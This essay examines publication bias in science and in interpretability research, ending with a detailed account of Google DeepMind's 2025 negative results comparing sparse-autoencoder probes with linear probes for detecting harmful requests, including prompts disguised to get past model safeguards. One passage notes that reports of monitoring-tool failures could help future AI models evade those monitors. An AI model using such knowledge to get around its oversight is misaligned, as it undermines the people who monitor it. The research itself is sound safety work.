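Nissen and colleagues modelled how a research community decides whether a claim is true when it relies on a biased literature. Researchers test the claim repeatedly. A test of a false claim comes out positive with probability $\alpha$, and a test of a true claim comes out negative with probability $\beta$. All positive results are published, but only a fraction $\rho_0$ of negative ones are. After each publication, readers update their belief by Bayes' rule but wrongly assume there is no publication bias. Once their belief is close enough to certainty, they accept the claim as fact or discard it, and the testing stops.

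If tests have a false-positive rate $\alpha$ of 5% and a false-negative rate $\beta$ of 20%, each published positive result multiplies the odds that the claim is true by $(1-\beta)/\alpha = 16$, and each published negative result divides them by $(1-\alpha)/\beta = 4.75$. Suppose the claim is false, and all positive results are published but only 5% of negative ones are. Of 1,000 tests, 50 come out positive and 950 negative, so readers see 50 positive results and about 48 negative ones. Each pair of one positive and one negative result multiplies the odds by about 3.4, so further research makes readers more confident in the false claim.

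On average, belief in a false claim rises whenever

$$\rho_0 < \frac{\alpha \ln\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}}{(1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{\beta}},$$

which is about 9% at these error rates. Less reliable tests raise the requirement. With a false-negative rate of 40% and strict standards of proof, Nissen and colleagues found that a false claim was likely to be accepted unless negative results were at least a fifth as likely to appear as positive ones.

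Demanding more evidence before accepting a claim doesn't necessarily help. If each publication tends to raise belief in the claim, requiring more of them only makes it more certain that belief will reach the threshold for acceptance. When the false-positive rate was 25% and fewer than about 30% of negative results were published, stricter standards led the simulated community to accept more false claims. Selective reporting also raises the real false-positive rate above the one readers assume. If readers assume 5% and the real rate is 25%, some false claims become accepted as fact even when every negative result is published. True claims nearly always gain acceptance in the model, so most of the errors are false claims being accepted.

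Once most people believe a claim, a negative result becomes more surprising and perhaps easier to publish. Adding this effect to the model greatly reduced the number of false claims accepted. Nissen and colleagues cite an example from evolutionary biology, the hypothesis that animals with more symmetrical bodies are more attractive or mate more successfully. The first publications all reported strong associations, and a growing share of later ones found none.

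The model is deliberately simple, and its percentages aren't estimates for any real field. Real readers may partly discount what they read, and researchers often lose interest in a doubtful claim before anyone settles it. Nissen and colleagues also note that when results in either direction count as interesting, a biased literature on a nonexistent effect will contain contradictory results, which reveal the problem. Comparisons between a tool and a baseline mostly lack this safeguard, because usually only a win for the tool counts as a success.

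### Fields with a record of unpublished studies

Measuring publication bias directly requires a list of the studies people ran, published or not, and most fields don't have one. In *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014) used the list from a US programme that runs survey experiments for researchers who win a proposal competition, and traced what happened to 221 experiments from 2002 to 2012. Reviewers had approved every proposal and the programme required adequate statistical power, so poor quality is unlikely to explain much of the difference in which experiments got published.

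Journals published 62% of the 91 experiments that supported all or most of their hypotheses (strong results) and 21% of the 48 that supported few or none (null results). Most of this gap arose before any journal was involved, because researchers never wrote up 65% of the null results, compared with 4% of the strong ones. Journals published the written-up results at similar rates, 10 of 17 null results and 56 of 87 strong ones. Seventeen papers are too few to rule out a moderate bias among editors, and researchers may have written up only the null results they thought a journal would take.

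Twenty-six authors explained by email why they had not written up a null result. Fifteen thought the result had no chance of publication, even if they found it interesting, and nine had turned to other projects. The remaining two later published papers that supported their original hypotheses, using smaller and less representative samples than in their unpublished experiments.

In *Knowledge Production Processes*, Moniz, Druckman and Freese (2023) surveyed applicants to the same programme from the following years. Among the 107 funded projects in their survey, 75% of those with a statistically significant main result were published, compared with 46% of the others. The gap was about 30 percentage points, compared with 41 in the earlier period, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable because Franco and colleagues had a separate category for mixed results. In the later period, authors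 left 28% of the non-significant results unwritten. Journals accepted 82% of the papers they received with significant results and 81% of the rest. Moniz and colleagues suggest that the earlier study and the wider movement for open science led more authors to write up null results.

Where no list of studies exists, researchers can compare ordinary papers with registered reports, which journals review and accept based on the study plan, before the results are known. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, looked at the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary papers in psychology. The result was positive in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

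The 96% figure is suspicious even without the comparison to registered reports. If a typical study has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, only about 80% of tests would come out positive even if every hypothesis in psychology were true. Scheel notes in *Positive result rates in psychology* that the field's studies are notorious for low statistical power. Some combination of missing studies, selective reporting and HARKing must make up the difference. The comparison can't show how much each contributes, because registered reports guard against all of them. Part of the gap between the two formats may also come from the choice of topics, if researchers prefer registered reports for claims they already doubt.

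### Machine learning for fluid equations

McGreivy and Hakim examined a field much closer to interpretability, the use of neural networks to solve the equations that describe fluids. Numerical methods already solve these equations accurately, so neural networks are attractive mainly for their speed, and the existing methods are the baseline.

McGreivy and Hakim read the abstracts of 400 articles that cite one prominent success in the field. Of the 232 abstracts that mentioned results, 220 mentioned only positive ones, 12 mentioned both positive and negative ones, and none mentioned only negative ones. Criticism of an older method did not count as a negative result if the paper's own method then did better. The true share of purely negative abstracts in similar articles is therefore probably below about 1.3%. For comparison, Nissen and colleagues cite a survey of many disciplines in which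 more than 80% of papers from 2007 were positive. The sample may be somewhat skewed, since people who cite a success are often building on it. Authors also use abstracts to advertise what worked, so some failures may appear only in the body of a paper.

For the main part of their review, McGreivy and Hakim searched for every article that compared the speed of a neural network with that of a standard numerical method on a fluid equation. They found 82, of which 76 reported that the network was better, 4 that it was worse, and 2 a similar or mixed result. They checked the 76 successes against two rules. The first was to compare the two methods at equal accuracy or equal running time. A numerical method can run hundreds of times faster if the user accepts a coarser answer, so timing it at full precision against a rough neural network exaggerates the network's advantage. The second was to use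 a baseline that is efficient for the equation being solved.

Of the 76 articles, 60 broke at least one rule, 14 made a fair comparison and 2 were doubtful. The articles with fair comparisons tended to report smaller gains. McGreivy and Hakim emailed each article's authors and received 15 replies covering 23 articles. Six replies disagreed with the verdict, and the two changed six of their entries in response to the replies.

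They also reran the comparisons from ten articles with stronger baselines, and in seven cases the baseline beat the network. One of those articles had reported solving a simple equation up to a thousand times faster than a conventional solver. A different conventional method, with an error of about 1%, was more than ten times faster than the network. In another case the network still beat the baseline, but its advantage fell from up to a thousandfold to sevenfold. The ten articles were mostly highly cited ones on simple problems, so seven out of ten is not an estimate for the whole field.

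The weak baselines make the evidence for publication bias harder to interpret. McGreivy and Hakim take the split of 76 successes to 4 failures as a sign that many negative results are missing or have been presented as positive. But if most teams chose a baseline that was easy to beat, there may have been few negative results in the first place. In the AUC example, a baseline weak enough to give the tool an apparent advantage of 0.06 would let about 98 of every 100 studies pass the cut-off. Almost all the studies would then be published with positive results, but the literature would still be wrong about the tool.

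The evidence for selective reporting is more direct. Some articles gave running times for certain equations and not for others, and three reported a stronger baseline in the main text but used a weaker one for the claim in the abstract. McGreivy and Hakim also looked at 60 articles on physics-informed neural networks, which are popular but known to be much slower than standard methods on these problems. The researchers who trained the networks must have noticed this, because they had run standard methods to check the networks' accuracy. Only 5 of the 60 articles compared speed or computation required in the abstract, and 7 did so anywhere in the article. By contrast, 61 of the 76 articles that reported outperforming a standard method put the comparison in the abstract.

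The contrast between 8% and 80% overstates the difference in behaviour. Articles had to compare speeds somewhere to be included in the group of 76, but not in the other group. Some authors may also have thought the slowness too well known to mention. Even so, 53 of the 60 articles left out a comparison that anyone choosing a method would need.

The evidence that whole studies went unpublished is weaker. McGreivy and Hakim point to methods that succeeded on one equation in their original papers and did worse in later articles on other equations or settings. Publication bias would produce this pattern, but so would researchers starting with the problem that best suited their method. McGreivy and Hakim say they have evidence of biased reporting, but not proof. The number of abandoned neural-network projects is unknown because nobody kept a list of those started, as the survey programme did for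 its experiments.

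## Why failed interpretability studies go unpublished

Nobody keeps a list of interpretability projects, so the evidence on why failed ones go unpublished comes from surveys of science in general and from what interpretability researchers have written about their own decisions.

In 2024 Springer Nature surveyed more than 11,000 researchers across the sciences. *The positivity trap* (Winthrop, 2025) reports that 53% of them had obtained null results, counting inconclusive ones. Of that group, 68% had shared such results in some form and 30% had submitted them to a journal. *Challenges in publishing null results in a journal*, part of Springer Nature's report on the survey, states that 58% of those who had submitted a paper based mainly on null results said their latest one was accepted. So of every 100 researchers with null results, about 70 never submitted any and about 17 got their latest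 paper accepted. As in Franco and colleagues' study of survey experiments, most of the loss came before submission.

These percentages are of researchers, so someone who had ten null results and described one of them at a conference counts as having shared null results "in some form". The proportion of results that went unreported could therefore be much higher than 32%. The figures also combine fields with very different habits, and interpretability researchers have easier ways to share a failure than most researchers do.

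### Doubt about the result

Suppose a researcher builds a detector from a sparse autoencoder and it does worse than a linear probe. The researcher will probably first suspect a problem with the experiment, which is often reasonable. Gencoglu, van Gils and colleagues (2019), in *HARK Side of Deep Learning*, point out that an idea that failed because of poor implementation could still be influential once implemented properly. But finding out means checking the code, retraining the autoencoder and repeating the test at other settings, and the method may still be useless. The same weeks could go into a new project that might succeed. Karl and colleagues make this argument about reimplementing existing methods, which they say researchers rarely do because a new method is much more likely to be published.

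Google DeepMind's 2025 report on sparse autoencoders shows how much checking it can take to make a negative result convincing. After disappointing early results, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues suspected that their autoencoders had seen too little of the model's chat output. They trained new autoencoders entirely on chat data and fine-tuned the old ones in several ways. The detectors built on these autoencoders improved but still did worse than linear probes. Even then, the team found it "extremely hard to distinguish between fundamental issues and fixable issues".

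A student with a deadline might stop at the first disappointing result and be left with something inconclusive. Lee (2026) calls this an ambiguous failure in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*. Such a result isn't worth much to readers, so keeping it private is partly sensible, but nobody does the further work that would make it informative.

Every experimental science has this problem, but interpretability methods have an unusual number of adjustable settings. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, examined how researchers test a proposed circuit. The usual test disables everything outside the circuit and measures how well the model still performs. In the most studied example, GPT-2 has to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". The score is the percentage of the model's preference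 for "Mary" over "John" that survives:

$$\frac{F_{\text{Mary}}-F_{\text{John}}}{M_{\text{Mary}}-M_{\text{John}}}\times 100.$$

Here $M$ is the raw score that the intact model gives each name, and $F$ is the score with the rest of the network disabled.

Whoever runs such a test must make six choices:

- how finely to divide the network into parts
- whether to disable whole parts, single connections or complete paths
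- whether to replace the activations with zeros, noise, an average or activations from another prompt
- whether to do this at every token or only at some
- whether to remove information from a normal run or restore it to a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else

Even with only two options for each choice, the test would have 64 versions. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same combination. They also found that scores were very sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes. A researcher whose circuit scores badly therefore can't tell from the score alone whether the circuit is wrong or the test is unsuitable. The researcher can also keep trying versions until one gives a good score, and then publish as a success what would otherwise have been an unpublished failure.

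*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third paper later showed that both were partly right and that they could not be compared because they used different experimental methods. Someone who had tried and failed to reproduce either explanation would have had little chance of knowing why.

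Interpretability researchers also have no agreed score for deciding when to give up on a method. In image classification, researchers can tell that a new method has failed if it does badly on the standard test sets. Autoencoders can't be checked against known correct answers in this way, so a poor score on one proxy metric is much weaker evidence of failure.

The lack of an agreed score and the number of settings are both well documented, but their effect on publication is conjecture. The lack of a score could even help some failures get published. Karl and colleagues blame machine learning's neglect of negative results largely on reviewers who expect each new method to beat the best existing score. Reviewers can't apply this rule so easily where no such score exists.

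### Little reward for writing it up

If a negative result holds up when checked, the researcher has to decide whether to spend more time writing it up. Springer Nature asked 1,489 researchers why they had never tried to share their null results even though they thought sharing them was important. The most common concern, chosen by 69%, was that journals were unlikely to accept them. Respondents also expected fewer citations (35%), saw no incentive (32%) or thought it would take too long (20%). Only 4% doubted that null results were useful.

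The second most common concern, at 52%, was not knowing where to submit. This should matter less in interpretability, because anyone can post a failed experiment on LessWrong. But academic employers generally give little credit for forum posts.

Lan and colleagues, who are interpretability researchers, write that checking other people's work in their field brings little prestige or career benefit, especially when it concerns only a small part of a paper. They say that useful corrections and negative results end up in social media threads, chat servers and private messages, where newcomers can't easily find them. They are arguing for a new reviewing platform and don't measure how often this happens.

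Miller and two colleagues rewrote earlier circuit experiments from scratch, which is much more likely to expose bugs and poor design choices than rerunning the original code. One of the three has since said that many AI safety papers contain important errors that mostly go unnoticed, but that reimplementing someone else's experiments takes a lot of time and is "often not very much rewarded". This author did it mainly because the team was building a software library, so the work was useful beyond the paper. Researchers with no other use for the code would have less reason to start.

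Failures can also be published without attracting attention. A commenter on Google DeepMind's report recalled comparing linear probes with several simple alternatives in 2023. The probes classified well but relied mostly on accidental patterns in the data, and their directions didn't work for steering. The difference between the two classes' average activations worked much better. These results appeared only as one figure in a larger paper, and the commenter thought in hindsight that they might have deserved their own. Someone searching for studies of failed steering methods would probably not have found them.

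Independent researchers don't face the same career pressures, but they still have limited time. *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects Q1 Q2 2025* (2025) covers failed independent projects from a sabbatical, but only those that "still have something to say". Being uninteresting is probably the most common reason for leaving a failure out, and the hardest to criticise.

Lee argues that research communities had little reason to write down failures when readers needed longer to find a record of one than to repeat the experiment. According to Lee, language models have reversed this by making large collections of failures easy to search. This is plausible, though Lee reports no experiments. Language models also make new projects easier to start, so the choice between documenting an old failure and trying something new may not change much.

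### Reviewers

The organisers of BlackboxNLP (2026), an annual workshop on interpreting language models, say that incremental work on the reliability of published findings is "typically challenging to publish". Their examples are studies showing that a popular method gives plausible explanations even for an untrained network, or that an interesting phenomenon appears only in certain data sets or models. They created a special track for such papers partly for this reason. They are well placed to know, but they give no rejection rates.

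Reviewers can object that a negative result is too predictable to be interesting or too surprising to trust. Most new ideas fail, so the failure of an unknown method is unsurprising, and even Karl and colleagues, who want more negative results published, see little point in publishing a predictable one. When a popular method fails, the result is surprising, and they say the authors need especially careful experiments and accessible code to show that a bug isn't responsible. A positive result doesn't need to be surprising if the new method clearly beats the best existing one. Each of these standards is defensible by itself, but together they hold negative results to a higher standard than positive ones.

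Strong negative papers do get published. The International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's most selective venues, accepted *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* in 2025 and another critical study, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, in 2026. Both are about the field's best-known tool, so their acceptance doesn't show how reviewers would treat the failure of a method that few people use.

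Outside interpretability, the evidence that reviewers reject papers for being negative is mixed. In both studies of the US survey-experiment programme, journals accepted submitted null results at about the same rate as submitted positive ones. In Springer Nature's survey, 93% of authors whose papers were rejected thought the null results played a part, but authors usually can't know this.

The 58% acceptance rate also doesn't show how much effort publication took. One physicist went through three rejections before finding a journal for a null result, while a positive result typically takes one submission. After a first rejection, a medical researcher tried 11 more journals over two years and succeeded only after rewriting the paper to sound less negative.

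Gencoglu and colleagues concede that it is hard to separate authors' reluctance to publish negative results from reviewers' preferences. In interpretability, it is documented that researchers expect negative results to be hard to publish, but it is not known how much, if at all, reviewers are biased against them.

### A small field with a shared tool

Much interpretability research since 2023 has concerned sparse autoencoders, and the groups working on them overlap. For example, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda co-wrote both Google DeepMind's report and *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. A junior researcher who finds that autoencoders fail at some task may therefore have to report this to the people who built them, some of whom could later review the researcher's papers or job applications.

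Researchers in other fields have reported such consequences. In Springer Nature's survey, a social scientist described tension with another group after publishing null results on a measure that the group promoted. A physics professor reported losing a grant because of a paper, now well cited, which showed that a famous group's method was unreliable in some cases. These experiences seem uncommon, since only 6% of the researchers who had published null results reported any harm to their careers. There is no comparable public account from interpretability, so it is only a guess that fear of colleagues keeps failed studies unpublished.

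Failures may also go unpublished because researchers in a small field tell each other about them. If the few groups training autoencoders have already heard about a failure in conversation, the researcher may see no need to write it up. This hurts newcomers and outsiders, who depend most on published papers.

Heavy investment in a tool could have a similar effect by encouraging researchers to treat every failure as something the next version will fix. Smith and colleagues say that they and much of the field had put a lot of energy into autoencoders, and they speculate that the field had over-invested. But they say their main reason for running the test was to find out whether this investment was worthwhile.

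*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a reflection on the work behind *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, shows that researchers' hopes can make a negative result unwelcome. The team recalls being "initially tricked by promising results" that disappeared whenever they found a stronger baseline. This discouraged them because they "really wanted SAEs to win", until they realised that a rigorous negative result was also a contribution. Their account can't show how often such hopes prevent publication, because a team that gave up when discouraged would have had no paper to reflect on.

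### Employers and funders

Researchers who had not tried to share their null results cited their colleagues' reluctance much more often than an outright ban. Of the 1,489 in this group, 25% said that their co-authors or research group wouldn't want to share the results, 19% worried that nobody would pay the publication costs, and 9% said that their institution or funder didn't permit it.

Funders can discourage researchers from reporting negative results. Gencoglu and colleagues argue that reviewers favour grant proposals that build on encouraging earlier results, which gives applicants a reason to leave out failures. *Reproducibility* (2025), a paper on AI governance, likewise lists funding that favours positive outcomes among the reasons why AI researchers seldom publish negative ones, though it relies on literature about science in general for this point.

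Companies may suppress failed studies for commercial reasons, but this is conjecture, as there is no public evidence that any company has blocked a report of a failed interpretability method. Large AI companies employ many of the best-known interpretability researchers. Publishing a failure could embarrass a company that has presented the tool as part of its safety work, or save a competitor from repeating the mistake. Google DeepMind nevertheless published results that counted against autoencoders it had released for others to use. That one case is weak evidence about other companies, and successful suppression would leave no public trace.

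### Fear of speeding up AI

Some researchers think that certain interpretability findings should stay private because a better understanding of neural networks may make it easier to build more powerful ones, perhaps before anyone knows how to make them safe. A commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* recalls that one trigger for this debate was H3, a language-model design whose creators drew on interpretability research into how models recall earlier text. AI safety researchers worried that their own field had helped to produce it. The commenter, who took part in the debate, doubts that H3 should change anyone's view much in either direction.

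Those who favour caution point out that nobody can reliably take back a published insight. They also argue that interpretability's small effect on AI capabilities so far may only reflect how little the field has understood. A tool that eventually explains a network well enough to make it safe might also show engineers how to make it more capable. One proposal is to show risky findings to a small trusted group first and publish the rest as usual. Others would go further and create a closed community whose members share their work freely, but only with each other.

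Opponents reply that most progress in AI has come from scale and trial and error, and very little from understanding networks. They expect secrecy to do more damage to interpretability, a small field that needs recruits and many users to improve its tools. Some add that researchers should usually choose a different project if theirs is too dangerous to publish. Much of the disagreement is about whether interpretability can become useful for safety without being about equally useful for building stronger systems.

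Even the cautious side's argument gives little reason to withhold failures. A report that an autoencoder detects harmful requests less well than a linear probe doesn't show anyone how to build a more powerful model. If researchers withheld only their most powerful insights, they would mainly withhold successes, and the published record would make interpretability look less effective than it is, which is the opposite of the usual publication bias.

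The concern could still keep failed studies unpublished in three ways. A closed project keeps its failed experiments private along with its successful ones. A detailed report on how a monitoring tool fails could help developers, or future AI models that read it, get around the tool. Experienced researchers have also complained that newcomers worry far too much about publishing something dangerous, and a newcomer who is afraid to publish anything will not publish failures either. However, there is no documented case of anyone withholding a failed interpretability study for these reasons.

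## Google DeepMind's 2025 report on sparse autoencoders

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would do less work on sparse autoencoders. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explained the decision in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, a forum post about an experiment in which autoencoders did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful requests. The team had spent much of 2024 on autoencoders and had released a large set of them, Gemma Scope, for other researchers.

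### Why the team chose a practical test

The most ambitious hope for autoencoders was that their latents would match a definite set of concepts that the model uses. By 2025 the team thought existing autoencoders were far from this, and doubted that such a set exists. Latents often activated weakly on text that didn't fit their descriptions. Some also showed feature absorption, in which a latent for a general concept fails to activate in certain cases because a more specific latent activates instead.

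An imperfect understanding of a model could still help researchers find out why it misbehaved or whether it was hiding its goals, but nobody could tell whether better reconstruction scores were bringing this closer. The team reasoned that if autoencoders would one day help with such ambitious tasks, "they should enable us to do something new today". It looked for a downstream task that had an objective score, mattered to people outside interpretability, and gave autoencoders a plausible advantage. The team would also have taken it as a good sign if the autoencoders had come close to a strong baseline while working in a substantially different way. If they failed, the task could still be used to test later autoencoders.

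Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher who later argued with the team about the experiment, accepts the similar premise that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should be useful already. The premise could be wrong, because a tool might be useless until its dictionary of concepts is nearly complete and then become useful for many things at once. The team's reasoning is therefore stronger against the claim that current autoencoders are a major advance than against the claim that future ones could be.

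### Why sparse probes might have generalised better

An ordinary linear probe is dense, meaning it gives a weight to every number in the activations. A sparse probe uses only a few autoencoder latents. Because autoencoders train without labels, the team expected the dense probe to win on prompts like those in the training data, but it was less clear which would do better on unfamiliar ones.

Smith and colleagues distinguish three kinds of pattern that a probe can learn. Noise is specific to the training examples and disappears even on new prompts of the same kind. A spurious correlation holds throughout one kind of data but not elsewhere, for instance if the harmful prompts in a dataset happen to be longer. The true signal holds everywhere. With enough data, either probe can avoid fitting noise, so success on new kinds of prompts depends mainly on whether it learns the true signal or the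 spurious correlations.

A dense probe has thousands of weights and can combine many weak correlations. The team assumed that harmful intent was a fairly simple combination of basic concepts, such as danger and violence, and that a good autoencoder would represent each concept with its own latent or small group of latents. They expected that a probe restricted to a few latents would have to rely on the most important concepts and should therefore generalise better than a dense probe.

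### The experiment

The team used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, a language model that Google released for anyone to run. They took activations from layer 20, which gave the most reliable results. They counted a prompt as harmful if the user wanted help with something harmful, whether or not the model refused.

The training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety test set, with harmless prompts from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions. The out-of-distribution prompts included a second set of harmful requests, a set of toxic-sounding prompts that models often refuse by mistake, and internal chat data.

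The team made the task harder by adding text to some harmful prompts to disguise them or get around the model's safeguards. It also made some harmful-looking prompts harmless by keeping the original text but changing the task, for example to counting the words in the text. The training data included four kinds of disguise and two kinds of harmless task, and the out-of-distribution (OOD) set used two new kinds of each. Where disguises varied in strength, the team put the weaker ones in the training data. The dataset had 4,046 training prompts, 1,014 validation prompts of the same kind and 3,850 OOD prompts.

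A prompt contains many tokens, so a probe needs a rule for combining their values. Taking the highest value across the prompt generally worked best, but using only the token that ends the user's message did about as well. The team suspects that the model gathers information about harm at that token.

The sparse probes used between 1 and 50 latents. The team chose these latents either by taking those whose average activity differed most between harmful and harmless prompts, or by fitting a probe with a penalty that pushed most weights to zero and then refitting it on the latents that remained. The two methods gave similar results.

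The team also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations. This would have little practical use, but it tests whether the autoencoder preserves the relevant information. In the notation used earlier, such a probe computes

$$w\cdot\hat{x}+b = (W_{\text{dec}}^{\top}w)\cdot z + (w\cdot b_{\text{dec}}+b),$$

which is a weighted sum of all the latents plus a constant. If this probe does badly too, the restriction to a few latents can't be the whole problem.

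After the disappointing early results, the team retrained or fine-tuned its autoencoders on chat data, because the existing ones for chat models had been trained only on ordinary text formatted as user messages, with none of the model's replies. It also tried resetting some latents before fine-tuning, in case all of them already represented other concepts, and adding the experiment's harmful and harmless prompts to the fine-tuning data. These variations made no clear difference, and the team used the fine-tuned autoencoders for the main comparison because they were the quickest to work with.

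### Results

The linear probe on the original activations was almost perfect everywhere, including on the out-of-distribution prompts. Single latents did clearly worse. Smith and colleagues write in the summary of their post that single latents failed to fit even the training data, but they add in the results section that the best latent from a fine-tuned autoencoder came close to the linear probe in some cases.

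The report's summary and results section also differ on larger sparse probes. According to the summary, a probe needed about 20 latents to fit the training data, but according to the results section, five or more largely closed the gap. The two figures may reflect different standards for a good fit. The difference matters for understanding the detector, because five latents are much easier to check than 20. The main finding is the same in both sections, and is the opposite of what the team had predicted. Sparse probes with enough latents did nearly perfectly on familiar prompts and distinctly worse on the OOD prompts, while the dense probe generalised well.

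Fine-tuning on chat data closed only about half the gap between the autoencoder probes and the dense probe. Probing the reconstruction also reduced performance, mostly on the OOD prompts:

| | Training | Same kind, held out | OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC of linear probe on activations | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| AUC lost with original autoencoder's reconstruction | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| AUC lost with fine-tuned autoencoder's reconstruction | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

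On the out-of-distribution prompts, the linear probe scored a random harmless prompt above a random harmful one in about 1 in 1,000 comparisons. This error rate rose to about 1 in 20 with the original autoencoder's reconstruction and about 1 in 25 with the fine-tuned one's, so fine-tuning recovered only about a fifth of the lost performance on this measure.

A loss this large is unlikely to be due to chance in which prompts were chosen. If half of the out-of-distribution prompts were harmful, a standard approximation gives a 95% margin of error of about 0.007 for an AUC of 0.95. The real margin is wider because many prompts shared a disguise and so weren't independent. A different pair of new disguises could have produced a noticeably larger or smaller gap.

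### The question-mark latent

The autoencoders did help the researchers find a flaw in the experiment's data. In an early version, one of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers then found that the harmful prompts were all instructions and only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could score well by detecting questions without learning anything about harm. The two sets also differed in other ways, such as how often prompts ended in brackets. The team standardised the formatting before running the main comparison.

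Cleaning the data also helped the linear probe, which would presumably have otherwise learned the same false cues and done worse on unfamiliar prompts. The final scores therefore understate what the autoencoders contributed, as Smith and colleagues acknowledge. They doubt they would have noticed the question marks using linear probes alone, unless they had read through the data. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found similar flaws in other data sets by looking at the texts that most strongly activated a linear probe, so an autoencoder may not have been necessary.

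The incident also undermines the original case for sparse probes, because limiting a probe to a few concepts doesn't help if some of the most predictive ones are irrelevant. The autoencoder had an interpretable latent for question marks, and a method that picked the most predictive latents would have chosen it.

### Four explanations

Smith and colleagues offer four explanations for the failure. The first is that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, so even a perfect autoencoder wouldn't allow a good sparse probe. That could be a fundamental problem with autoencoders, because people want to detect things like harmful intent. Harmful intent might instead be a vague category that depends on the labellers' values, though it would then be surprising that the linear probe generalised so well.

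The second explanation is that the basic concepts exist in the model but the autoencoder learned them badly. The third is that some of these concepts are missing from its dictionary, so the probe has to approximate them with other latents. Better training might fix either problem. The fourth is that the autoencoder represents spurious correlations just as well as the true signal, as with the question marks. In that case, researchers could improve a sparse probe by removing the irrelevant latents, but the team had already gained much of this benefit by cleaning the data.

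The team guesses that several of these explanations apply. The reconstruction results suggest that an autoencoder loses some relevant information, which fits the second and third explanations. But the probe on the reconstruction was almost perfect on familiar prompts, so it may instead have learned cues that stopped working on the new ones. Training a probe on reconstructions of some out-of-distribution prompts and testing it on others would help settle this. If it did nearly as well as a probe on the original activations, the reconstructions had kept the relevant information.

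### What the team concluded

The team lowered the priority of fundamental research on sparse autoencoders, at least for a while. It no longer expected that a little more work would make them a general solution for understanding models, and it speculated that the field was "somewhat over invested" in them. It planned instead to compare models before and after further training, and to study models deliberately trained to deceive and models that reason at length before answering.

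Smith and colleagues called the results of the harmful-intent experiment "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". Other groups had also reported disappointing results for autoencoders on other probing tasks, on steering and on removing knowledge from a model, though the probing study, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, shared authors with the report and so wasn't fully independent. The few clear successes against baselines mostly involved simple concepts or contrived settings. The team argued that if autoencoders were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where they beat the baselines.

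The DeepMind team also said that sparse autoencoders weren't useless and that other researchers shouldn't all stop working on them. The team still expected autoencoders to help in exploring puzzling behaviour, and said it might return to the research if someone made progress on their main flaws. It advised researchers to spend less effort on the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction and more on finding out what limits autoencoders on real tasks. The team was more enthusiastic about linear probes, which had done better than it expected and which it thought companies could already use for monitoring that takes little compute.

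The team's members disagreed about how much weight to give the experiment. In the discussion after publication, co-author Neel Nanda said it was only one factor in the decision, though an emotionally prominent one. Another co-author, Arthur Conmy, had become less optimistic about interpretability in general and had moved towards other work.

### Objections to the test

Marks argues that even a perfect autoencoder, one that split the activations into understandable concepts and left nothing out, might have failed the test, because a probe using a few of those concepts might generalise no better than a dense one. On this view, the experiment tested the general hypothesis that classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, and the negative result reveals little about autoencoders in particular. Marks would prefer a test in which people read the latents and decide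 which ones the probe may use. The team had done something like this when it found the question marks, but it then corrected the data for both methods.

Nanda replied that a complete and clear set of concepts should have done better. He would have accepted a small shortfall, but thought a large one suggested that the autoencoder hadn't found the right concepts, either because its training was poor or because harmful intent isn't a single concept in the model. Smith and colleagues partly conceded Marks's point, writing that they had become much less sure that even an ideal autoencoder should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. This weakens the experiment as evidence about whether autoencoders find a model's true concepts, but the linear probe was still the better detector on these prompts.

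Another commenter thought the comparison unfair because the researchers had started with a human concept and looked for it in the model. The model might use a slightly different concept, and an autoencoder that correctly found it would still score lower. The commenter suggested predicting what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse, instead of how people labelled the prompt. This would better test whether latents describe the model, but a company that wants to catch harmful requests needs a detector that matches its own definition of harm.

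The commenter also argued that an autoencoder starts at a disadvantage because its reconstruction can't contain more information than the original activations. That is true of the information, but a probe on the autoencoder's latents could still, in principle, have outperformed a linear probe on the activations. The encoder sets each latent to zero below a threshold, so a probe on the latents can draw distinctions that no weighted sum of the activations can.

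The linear probe had an AUC of 0.999, so a sparse probe could improve on it by at most about 0.001. The experiment could therefore show that autoencoders were worse or about as good, but not that they were usefully better. Tsatsos's linear probes did much worse on unfamiliar prompts, so harder versions of the task exist. A comparison on one of those would be a better test of whether sparse probes ever have an advantage.

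The experiment also covered only one kind of judgement in one model, and its claim about new disguises depends on two examples. Smith and colleagues say they can't confidently extend the result to all unfamiliar data. Within its scope, the negative result is strong because the baseline was good and the team, which had a stake in the losing method, tried several ways to improve it.

### A forum post instead of a paper

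Smith and colleagues described the post as research notes that they "didn't consider a good fit for turning into a paper". In this format, they could publish the experiment along with their reasons for changing direction, including guesses reviewers might have asked them to remove.

It also meant that nobody outside the team had to approve the text first. A reviewer might have caught the conflicting statements about how many latents a probe needs. The published version still contained two "TODO" reminders to add links, and a reader pointed out a mistake in a figure caption. However, other specialists publicly criticized the experiment in detail, and some of the authors replied. LessWrong also added the post to its curated list, partly because it reported negative results and partly because the authors seemed well calibrated about how far to change their minds.

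Some of the notes had little to do with the failure. One dealt with latents that activate on more than about 10% of tokens and often have no clear meaning. The usual sparsity penalty limits the average number of active latents, so a few can be active most of the time if the others rarely are. The team added a term that grows with the square of each latent's frequency, which largely eliminated the very frequent latents and made reconstruction only slightly worse.

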